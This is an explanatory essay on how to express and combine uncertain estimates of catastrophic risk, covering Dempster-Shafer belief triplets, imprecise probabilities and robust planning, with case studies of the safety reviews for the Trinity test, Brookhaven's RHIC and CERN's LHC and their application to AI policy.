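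Lohn uses triplets to show how little we know about the 250-fold gap between the sceptical and concerned forecasters. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The two groups would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and differ only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doubts that this is what happened, because the groups gave different reasons. The concerned forecasters pointed to more intelligent species that had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Nobody can tell without asking the forecasters more questions. Lohn would have officials ask how strong the evidence is that catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

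A high Plausibility is easy to misread. Any disaster that nobody has studied has a Plausibility close to 1, because nobody has gathered evidence against it. Lohn expects "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI and suggests that they may motivate more aggressive policy. It would be a mistake for ministers to adopt such a policy because they took a Plausibility of 0.997 to mean that catastrophe was nearly certain.

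### Combining sources that disagree

A minister will hear from several experts and need to combine their evidence. Lohn illustrates Dempster's rule, this theory's original method for doing so, with a courtroom example. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If a witness is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from her testimony, and the person she accuses may still be guilty. Mrs Peacock's testimony alone therefore gives a Belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt, and the remaining 0.2 represents ignorance rather than belief in his innocence.

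Assume that there was only one killer and that one witness's reliability has no bearing on the other's. That leaves four cases:

| Mrs Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Chance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard is guilty |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum is guilty |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | None |

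Dempster's rule throws out the impossible case and divides the others by the remaining 0.40. This gives a Belief of 0.5 that Mustard did it and 0.375 that Plum did, with 0.125 left to ignorance. The computer scientist Ronald Yager's alternative adds the impossible case's 0.60 to ignorance instead, which gives 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance. Yager's rule therefore leaves a jury mostly ignorant when two good witnesses contradict each other.

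The choice of rule also matters for AI, and so does how analysts interpret experts' estimates. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The remaining 85% and 80% could represent either ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen. An analyst might also decide that each expert is only 30% reliable and assign the other 70% to ignorance.

| Reading of the remaining 85% and 80% | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
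|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

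An analyst could report a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32% based on the same two statements. If experts supplied their own triplets, the analyst would have less freedom, but would still have to pick a rule and decide how much to trust the experts.

Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have looked at the same evidence. It works roughly like an average and leaves ignorance at 0.7 in this example. Dempster's rule assumes the sources are independent and reduces ignorance to 0.5. If the two experts had read the same articles, that reduction would be unjustified, just as it would be wrong to count two safety arguments with a shared flaw as separate support.

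### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives a version of his example in which one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and rescales what is left by dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

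The first doctor gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none, so if both are perfectly reliable, only a tumour is left. But nobody should assume that both are perfectly reliable. Sentz and Ferson describe Shafer's remedy, which is to discount each source for unreliability before combining them. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, Belief in a tumour falls from 100% to about 1%, while meningitis and concussion get about 47% each.

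Lohn calls such paradoxes an important shortcoming, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). The brief offers Yager's rule as an alternative and advises analysts to choose a method that suits the conflict, since no method is always best. Yager's rule avoids the absurd diagnosis but puts 0.9999 into ignorance, so a tumour becomes fully plausible even though both doctors nearly ruled it out. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the statistical software R, remodels the case so that the answer matches that of a third rule, which is suitable when at least one source is right but nobody knows which. That rule gives a tumour a Plausibility of about 2%, which seems much closer to what a sensible patient would conclude.

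AI risk has this kind of conflict, with prominent experts on both sides close to certain. Any combined figure will depend heavily on how reliable the analyst thinks they are, and nobody can score that judgement either.

### Ranges of probability

A more familiar way to admit ignorance is to give a range, such as 1% to 20%. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability that fits the evidence. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, every member says 50%. If nobody has tossed the coin and it may be bent, their answers range from 0 to 100%. Someone who had to give a single probability would say 50% in both cases.

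Sentz and Ferson treat Belief and Plausibility as the two ends of such a range, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail once an analyst has combined conflicting sources. The top of an expert's range also isn't necessarily an upper bound on the risk, since it may only be the highest figure that expert was willing to give.

Someone who expresses complete ignorance as a range from 0 to 100% can never narrow that range with ordinary evidence. Starting probabilities of 0 and 100% don't change, and the probabilities between them still fill the whole range after updating. A government that declared itself completely ignorant about AI catastrophe would therefore keep the same range however many tests it ran, unless it first ruled out some probabilities.

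New information can also widen a range. Suppose someone writes a claim you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. You can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with the claim showing, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your range for heads is now 0 to 100%.

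### Planning without a forecast

Some analysts prefer not to estimate the probability. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND for deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree how likely future events are or how actions lead to results. RAND's analysts start with a plan, whereas the usual procedure is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan and run it again.

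In 2007 Lempert and colleagues tested a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which had ignored climate change, against 200 simulated futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, meaning it ran at least 20% over its expected cost. The failures shared three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the aquifers, and larger than expected effects of climate change on imported water. Any one of these alone was manageable. Checking supply against demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25. Lempert and colleagues wrote that even local people who doubted climate change could support this plan, though they were describing their own method.

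In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to AI. They took four kinds of threat, such as loss of control and AI-assisted biological attack, and sought eight contrasting scenarios for each. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario, and ranked those capabilities under five decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, while another used only the most severe scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. When the ranking counted only capabilities that would stop a crisis outright, containing a deployed system came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%.

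If that pattern held up, a government could start some preparations before settling how likely a catastrophe is. So far the pattern is only an illustration, because the team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each.

Leaving out probabilities also doesn't remove the need to judge which futures matter. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, so adding five more cyberattack scenarios would raise the ranking of cyber defences. They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency-planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They try to limit this bias by choosing the dimensions of their scenarios in advance, but that choice still requires judgement.

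### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who hold that a rational person's uncertainty should take the form of exact probabilities, think all these methods only postpone choosing one. Suppose a regulator can delay an AI model at a cost of $1 billion, and the delay would eliminate the risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On average, delay pays if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. A regulator who approves the release is acting as if the probability were lower, even if the official statement mentions only "deep uncertainty". Stating the number would let critics challenge it and compare it with the numbers implied by the regulator's other decisions. If one office acts as if the risk were 1 in 10,000 and another as if it were 1 in 20, the government could probably buy more safety for the same money.

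The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of how using a range of probabilities can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a coin may have any bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second does the reverse. Each bet on its own has an expected value between −$10 and $15, so a person whose range for heads is 0 to 100% may see no reason to accept either. But taking both guarantees a $5 gain. A government that considers safeguards one at a time could turn down a worthwhile pair in the same way. Other philosophers have since found rules for making decisions with ranges that forbid refusing both bets, though critics say those rules lead to strange choices in other cases.

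Bayesians also argue that people can give a single probability and still express their ignorance, by saying how easily new evidence would change it. For the coin that has been tossed a hundred times, one more head moves the probability from 50% to about 50.5%. For the unknown coin, a Bayesian who considers every bias equally likely goes from 50% to 67% after one head. Experts on AI could likewise say what their estimate would become if a model passed or failed a particular test. And if an estimate of 25% is falsely precise, so are both ends of a range of 5% to 60%.

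Defenders of ranges reply that a forced choice doesn't reveal an exact belief. The regulator's approval implies only a probability below 1 in 1,000, which is consistent with a range of one in a million to one in 10,000. Some combinations of choices fit no single probability. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. Bayesians will call this a mistake or suspect that people fear a rigged urn, while defenders of ranges consider it a reasonable preference for known odds.

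The Bayesians' argument about scoring is harder to answer, because an expert who says "0 to 100%" can never be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary scoring rule always gives forecasters a strict incentive to report their true range. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gets around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. That person needs a method for turning the range into a decision, such as averaging it or assuming the worst. If forecasters knew that the user would take the midpoint, 40% to 80% would score the same as 50% to 70%. So the user announces several possible methods and the chance of using each, and the score depends on which one is drawn, which makes reporting the true range the forecaster's best strategy. This would help with questions that resolve often, but a first catastrophe would still be a single event.

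### One decision in four formats

The regulator who can delay a model for $1 billion could use each format differently. With a single risk estimate of 0.5%, the expected loss is $5 billion, so the delay is worth paying for. The regulator can also compare that loss with other dangers that the same budget could address, which is hard to do without a single number.

A range shows whether the experts' disagreement matters to the decision. If all their estimates fall between 0.2% and 10%, delay is worthwhile at every estimate, and nobody needs to settle who is right. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the decision depends on which experts the regulator trusts, and a published average would hide that.

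Triplets are most useful for deciding whether to use the delay for research. An expert who answers [0.25, 0.75, 0] expects to learn nothing more, while one who answers [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] thinks almost everything is still unknown. Robust methods can add new options, such as releasing to a few customers first and halting the release if an agreed warning sign appears.

An official can ask for both a single probability and a statement of the forecaster's ignorance. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities alongside the two new questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to attach a best guess to every range. If a forecaster records best guesses, outsiders could at least score that forecaster's guesses on questions that resolve sooner.

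## The Brookhaven collider reviews and their errors

The atomic bomb test of 1945 seems to have been the first experiment that scientists seriously suspected could end life on Earth. The explosion would make some nuclei in the surrounding air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Three physicists on the project, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, summarised the calculations in a 1946 report, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They found that at any temperature the air would lose more energy as radiation than it gained from the reactions.

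They did not give a probability of disaster, but one later became famous. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and reported that he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million. By her account, the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, looked for the source of this number and reports in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) that it can't be derived from the wartime analysis. Konopinski and colleagues mentioned only a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original research, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.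 The number also varies between accounts. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan) gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton said what Buck reported. If so, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of some 2.3 billion people, and he compared that limit with a risk nobody had calculated.

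### What a strangelet would have to do

In 1999 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After Scientific American published an article about the machine, a reader, W. L. Wagner, asked whether it might create black holes that would devour the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July issue that it would not, but that it might create a strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*), but a wave of alarmed newspaper stories followed.

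Protons and neutrons are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so quarks of only two kinds have to fill higher energy levels than the same number spread over three kinds. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that this reduction in energy might outweigh the strange quark's extra mass and make strange matter more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter, and nobody has ever observed one.

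A positively charged strangelet would attract electrons and sit harmlessly in the wall of the collider, like an unusual atomic nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, described the worst outcome in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999). In their scenario, the strangelet sinks to the centre of the Earth and consumes the whole planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

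Kent lists five conditions for such a disaster:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Negatively charged strangelets can be stable too.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce one that lasts long enough to matter.
4. It survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with one nucleus after another in a runaway reaction.

Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. But if those three held, the last two would be plausible as well.

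Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. The Department of Energy, which was responsible for RHIC, helped fund the research of all four. They finished in about two months, while the laboratory was already commissioning the machine.

### The evidence from the Moon and the stars

The panel believed that theory alone ruled out a disaster, but also looked for evidence from nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of which are heavy nuclei such as iron. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) estimated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei had taken place on the Moon in five billion years. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten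 years. If collisions made dangerous strangelets often enough for RHIC to produce one, those on the Moon should have produced about 10¹⁷, any one of which would have been enough to destroy it.

The weakness of this comparison is that the Moon's iron is stationary. At RHIC, two nuclei with equal and opposite momentum collide head-on, so whatever they produce can end up almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, anything created at rest relative to the collision's centre of mass moves through the Moon at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet would probably be about as fragile as a nucleus, so at that speed it would break up before it could stop and start growing. Dar and colleagues estimate that a strangelet would have a fair chance of surviving only below about a tenth of the speed of light. In their worst case, collisions produce strangelets only at low speeds relative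 to the centre of mass. Strangelets made on the Moon would then almost never survive, while those made at RHIC might.

Busza and colleagues thought this worst case unrealistic. They expected strangelets to come mainly from the fragments of the colliding nuclei, some of which would move slowly on the Moon. Even so, they allowed for the possibility that as few as one in ten million strangelets made on the Moon would survive. In the report's appendix, this assumption reduced the number of strangelets from 10¹⁷ to about 5 × 10⁹. Counting only collisions at RHIC's energy reduced it to 10,000. If the cosmic ray also had to be a nucleus about as heavy as gold, the number fell to 0.1, and the Moon's survival was no evidence of safety. The main text gave a safety factor of 10¹⁷ but none of these smaller numbers.

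Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of stationary targets by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on and between nuclei of similar energy, as at RHIC. Any slow strangelets they produced would drift in the gas between the stars until some of that gas formed a new star. If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet, an average star would have collected about 10¹⁶ × p of them. A strangelet would eventually consume the star in an explosion like a supernova, but astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If strangelets cause fewer than half of these, p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. This limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

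The table shows the main bounds for ten years of running. The last column multiplies each bound by the world population at the time, about six billion. Where it gives two figures, the second comes from the panel's revised report.

| Evidence | Collisions assumed to resemble RHIC's | Risk bound | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, then 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2, then 0.12 |
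| Moon | Gold-like on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵, then 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 120,000, then 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴, then 10⁻⁵ | 600,000, then 60,000 |
| Moon | Gold-like on iron, RHIC's energy | None | None |
| Supernovae | Heavy nuclei meeting nearly head-on | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

Dar and colleagues also considered a strangelet that would take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, and their bound for that case was 100 times weaker.

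### What the public heard

The panel announced that existing evidence, theory or both "firmly excluded" every disaster scenario, a phrase that Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* repeated to other physicists. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?*, Jaffe says there are "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. Marburger adds that nature has produced collisions of comparable energy for billions of years without any sign of disaster. He had made much the same argument in a laboratory statement in July, before the panel reported. Neither of his statements mentions the difference between a moving target and a stationary one.

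The panel wrote that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance". In the appendix, it said that the cases with bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

### Errors in interpreting the risk

Kent's main objection was that a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the risk of killing all six billion people allows for 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Since people are normally averse to risk, Kent argued, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

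The figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound, not a prediction, and Kent stressed that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. But an official who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high. If it would not be, the case for safety needs other evidence or arguments.

The claim about 500 million years was also wrong. Over that time, the bound allows about one dangerous strangelet, which means a 63% chance that the Earth would be destroyed. The panel made a similar mistake when it described the result of Dar and colleagues as 10⁸ times below "the value required for the safety of RHIC". If the risk were 10⁸ times higher, the collider would probably destroy the Earth within five years.

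In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how four capable physicists could have called a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth comfortable. If iron collisions at RHIC's energy are the right comparison and a disaster at RHIC were almost certain, collisions on the Moon should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon is one, and its chance of surviving is e^(−1), or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. Ruling out a risk with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three, so the bound in this case should have been 3 in 10,000.

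After Kent's criticisms, the panel removed the reassuring descriptions of its bounds. In the revised report, the panel members write that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit" on the risk. Kent considered this response adequate scientifically but not publicly. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought a new authorisation nor drew public attention to the changes. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the first version.

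### How small a risk is small enough

Kent compared the bounds with British rules on radioactive waste, which called for the risk to be reduced until it was below one in a million per year. The accidents covered by those rules would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five deaths as a representative figure. A one-in-a-million annual chance of five deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year. An accident that would kill all six billion people gives the same expected deaths if its chance is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Dar and colleagues' main bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, is two million times higher. If the lives of future generations count too, Kent's rough calculation lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

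One objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of research. Kent partly accepted this, since RHIC might contribute to a discovery that saved many lives. But he thought that people who would refuse to run RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people had already taken its benefits into account. The public had also heard that the risk was negligible, which is a different claim from saying that the benefits justify it.

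Staff at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed another standard, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids. Kent put that natural risk at roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. The bound from supernovae narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejected the test itself because deaths from natural causes do not justify an industry in causing a small number of additional deaths.

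It is hard to show that a risk meets the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, because the argument for a bound may be flawed. If the argument has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, the annual risk given such a flaw would have to be below 10⁻¹¹. Of the bounds in the table, only the panel's revised figure for lower-energy iron collisions is that low. In reply to a broader version of this worry, Kent said that nobody had seriously tried to lower the bounds. He thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have reduced them a great deal. He was willing to accept that some experiments might have to wait or never happen.

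Whether an experiment passes can depend on the limit chosen. With the supernova bound, RHIC would have met Ord and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths for a collider, but it would have failed Kent's unless other arguments lowered the bound enough. Kent therefore wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. He also wanted the risks researched and debated well in advance, with the participation of experts who had no stake in the result. Otherwise a safety review can look like public relations for a decision already made. CERN, which planned similar experiments, financially supported Kent's own work.

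*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) points out that US law largely leaves federal agencies to decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough. Yet when the same agencies regulate private companies, they often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. By 2016, Brookhaven had upgraded its collider, RHIC, and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

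### Errors in the physics

Kent also played devil's advocate, looking for flaws in the physics. In everyday research, scientists reasonably ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, but a 1% chance is enormous when the outcome could be the end of the world. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) noted that the bounds from the Moon fail if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei make dangerous strangelets. The panel had called the assumptions needed to defeat its lunar evidence "bizarre", but this assumption requires no strange pattern of speeds.

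The bound from supernovae depends on the speed at which strangelets break up. If that speed were 1% of the speed of light instead of 10%, the bound would be 1,000 times weaker under Dar and colleagues' formula. The bound also fails if strangelets last long enough to stop and grow on Earth but decay in space before a star forms. The panel acknowledged this gap in its revised report and thanked Kent and Wagner, whose letter had started the controversy, for correspondence about it. Because of the gap, the panel conceded that a worst-case analysis left "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

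The panel made a subtler error in treating our survival as evidence of safety. It had considered whether a collision could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The panel argued that any such disaster would have happened already, since cosmic rays have collided far more often and more violently than particles at RHIC. But Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nobody can observe their own planet's destruction. Even if such disasters were common, every observer would be living somewhere that had escaped them.

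Evidence that does not depend on our survival avoids this bias. For strangelets and black holes, Tegmark and Bostrom cited the survival of the other planets and of very old stars. Nobody could see the collapse of empty space coming, so they used the Earth's age to estimate that risk. If disasters often wiped out regions of space, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters happened more often than about once every 1.1 billion years, observers would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding themselves on a planet that formed as late as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. That bound is only several times weaker than the one someone might naively draw from billions of years of survival, even though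 the naive reasoning contains a serious logical error.

To get a bound for accelerators, Tegmark and Bostrom divided their bound for natural disasters by 1,000, because they read the Brookhaven report as showing that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. This gave 10⁻¹² per year, which they called "reassuringly small". Kent found an error in their first derivation, which he described in his reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. A hazard that destroys planets only after they form does not change when we should expect surviving planets to have formed. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes, and they use the Earth's formation date mainly for the collapse of empty space, which could wipe out a region before any planet formed there.

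Kent's second objection still applies to the revised figure. On the panel's more conservative assumptions, nature's rate was only ten times that of accelerators, which would raise the figure to 10⁻¹⁰ per year. Even 10⁻¹² is a thousand times Kent's proposed limit. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed report when Tegmark and Bostrom published.

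### What the theoretical arguments still established

None of these corrections weakened the theoretical case against strangelets. Calculations suggested that strange matter was probably unstable, and that small lumps would be even less stable because of their large surface relative to their volume. Searches over 15 years had found no strangelets. Models and data from lower-energy collisions indicated that strangelets become rapidly harder to produce as their mass increases, and that RHIC's higher energy would make production less likely. The strange quark's extra mass should also leave strange matter with too few strange quarks to be negatively charged. The panel argued that a disaster could happen only if several independent theoretical conclusions were all wrong.

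That is a strong argument, but nobody turned it into a probability. The panel also noted that some early studies had misapplied the theory of quarks and so predicted negatively charged strange matter over a wide range of conditions. Dar and colleagues trusted theory less than the panel did. They found it very hard to imagine RHIC producing a strangelet that survived, but wrote that theorists could not settle the question with the tools they had, so they turned to supernovae. The panel eventually relied on theory because the evidence from nature had gaps. Kent thought this might be defensible, but Brookhaven had originally given the public a different argument.

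Theory and observation together might have made a stronger case for safety than either alone. Kent knew of no published attempt to combine the two, and warned that they were not independent. The bounds from the Moon and supernovae depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, move and break up. If physicists had misunderstood strange matter badly enough for RHIC to be dangerous, those assumptions might have been wrong too.

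## The Large Hadron Collider reviews and the independence of reviewers

Physicists did combine theory and observation when they studied a different danger, at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in September 2008. CERN designed it to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider. Some people feared that it would make microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Between 1999 and 2008, physicists gave three reasons for dismissing that fear.

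### Three reasons in nine years

The Brookhaven panel gave the first reason in 1999. As Johnson recounts, Busza and colleagues found the gravity between colliding particles far too weak to form a black hole, and called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. They assumed that space has only three dimensions, and in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that their conclusion depended on this assumption. If space has further dimensions, too small to notice, gravity may seem weak only because it spreads into them. At very short distances it could then be strong enough for the LHC to make black holes. Steven Giddings, one of the theorists, suggested it could make about one per second.

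CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, set up a study group, which reported in 2003. Its members accepted that the LHC would make black holes if the new theories were right, but argued that these would evaporate almost at once. Their argument relied on Stephen Hawking's 1974 calculation that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest do so fastest. Nearly all physicists believe this, but nobody has observed the radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". Unruh later said that critics of the LHC had missed the point, because physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

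The third reason came from Giddings and Mangano (2008), who asked in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate, and looked to the stars for evidence. CERN's second safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), still gives evaporation as the expected outcome and uses the evidence from stars as a further argument in case evaporation doesn't happen. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) therefore goes too far in saying that CERN had by then stopped relying on evaporation.

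### The layers of the 2008 argument

For the LHC to destroy the Earth with a black hole, five things would all have to be true:

1. Space has extra dimensions of a kind that makes gravity strong at the LHC's energies.
2. Microscopic black holes are stable. Hawking would have to be wrong, and so would a more general rule of quantum mechanics, that an object made by colliding particles can decay back into particles unless some conservation law forbids it.
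3. The black holes lose their electric charge. Most would start with one, because they form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would make charged black holes too, and these would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived for billions of years.
4. A black hole trapped in the Earth grows large before the Sun dies, some five billion years from now.
5. Dense stars survive the same kind of black hole for a very long time.

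The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. The known way for a black hole to lose its charge relies on quantum effects much like those that cause evaporation, so the black hole would have to lose its charge but not evaporate. Giddings and Mangano assumed this for the sake of argument, though they knew of no consistent theory in which it happens.

A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth and even the Sun, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. The same difference in speed had weakened the Brookhaven panel's evidence from the Moon. Giddings and Mangano therefore needed a denser target. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, so it is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole. It must also have a weak magnetic field, because a strong one makes cosmic rays lose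 energy before they hit. Giddings and Mangano listed eight white dwarfs with weak fields, masses roughly equal to the Sun's or greater, and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years.

They also calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. It would hardly grow at first, because it would be far smaller than an atom and atoms are mostly empty space. The growth rate depends on the number of dimensions, counting time as one.

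| Dimensions | Shortest time for a black hole to threaten the Earth | What would have happened to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most extreme case) | About 300,000 years | White dwarfs gone within a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs gone about as quickly |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarfs consumed within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars consumed within about 10 million years |

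Neutron stars are even denser, but Giddings and Mangano trusted them less as evidence. Neutron stars have very strong magnetic fields, and the ways around that problem depend on what cosmic rays are made of and on a stream of neutrinos that nobody had yet measured.

The calculations for the Earth and for white dwarfs both depend on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, old white dwarfs should not exist. For every possible distance, at least one of the two arguments applies, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

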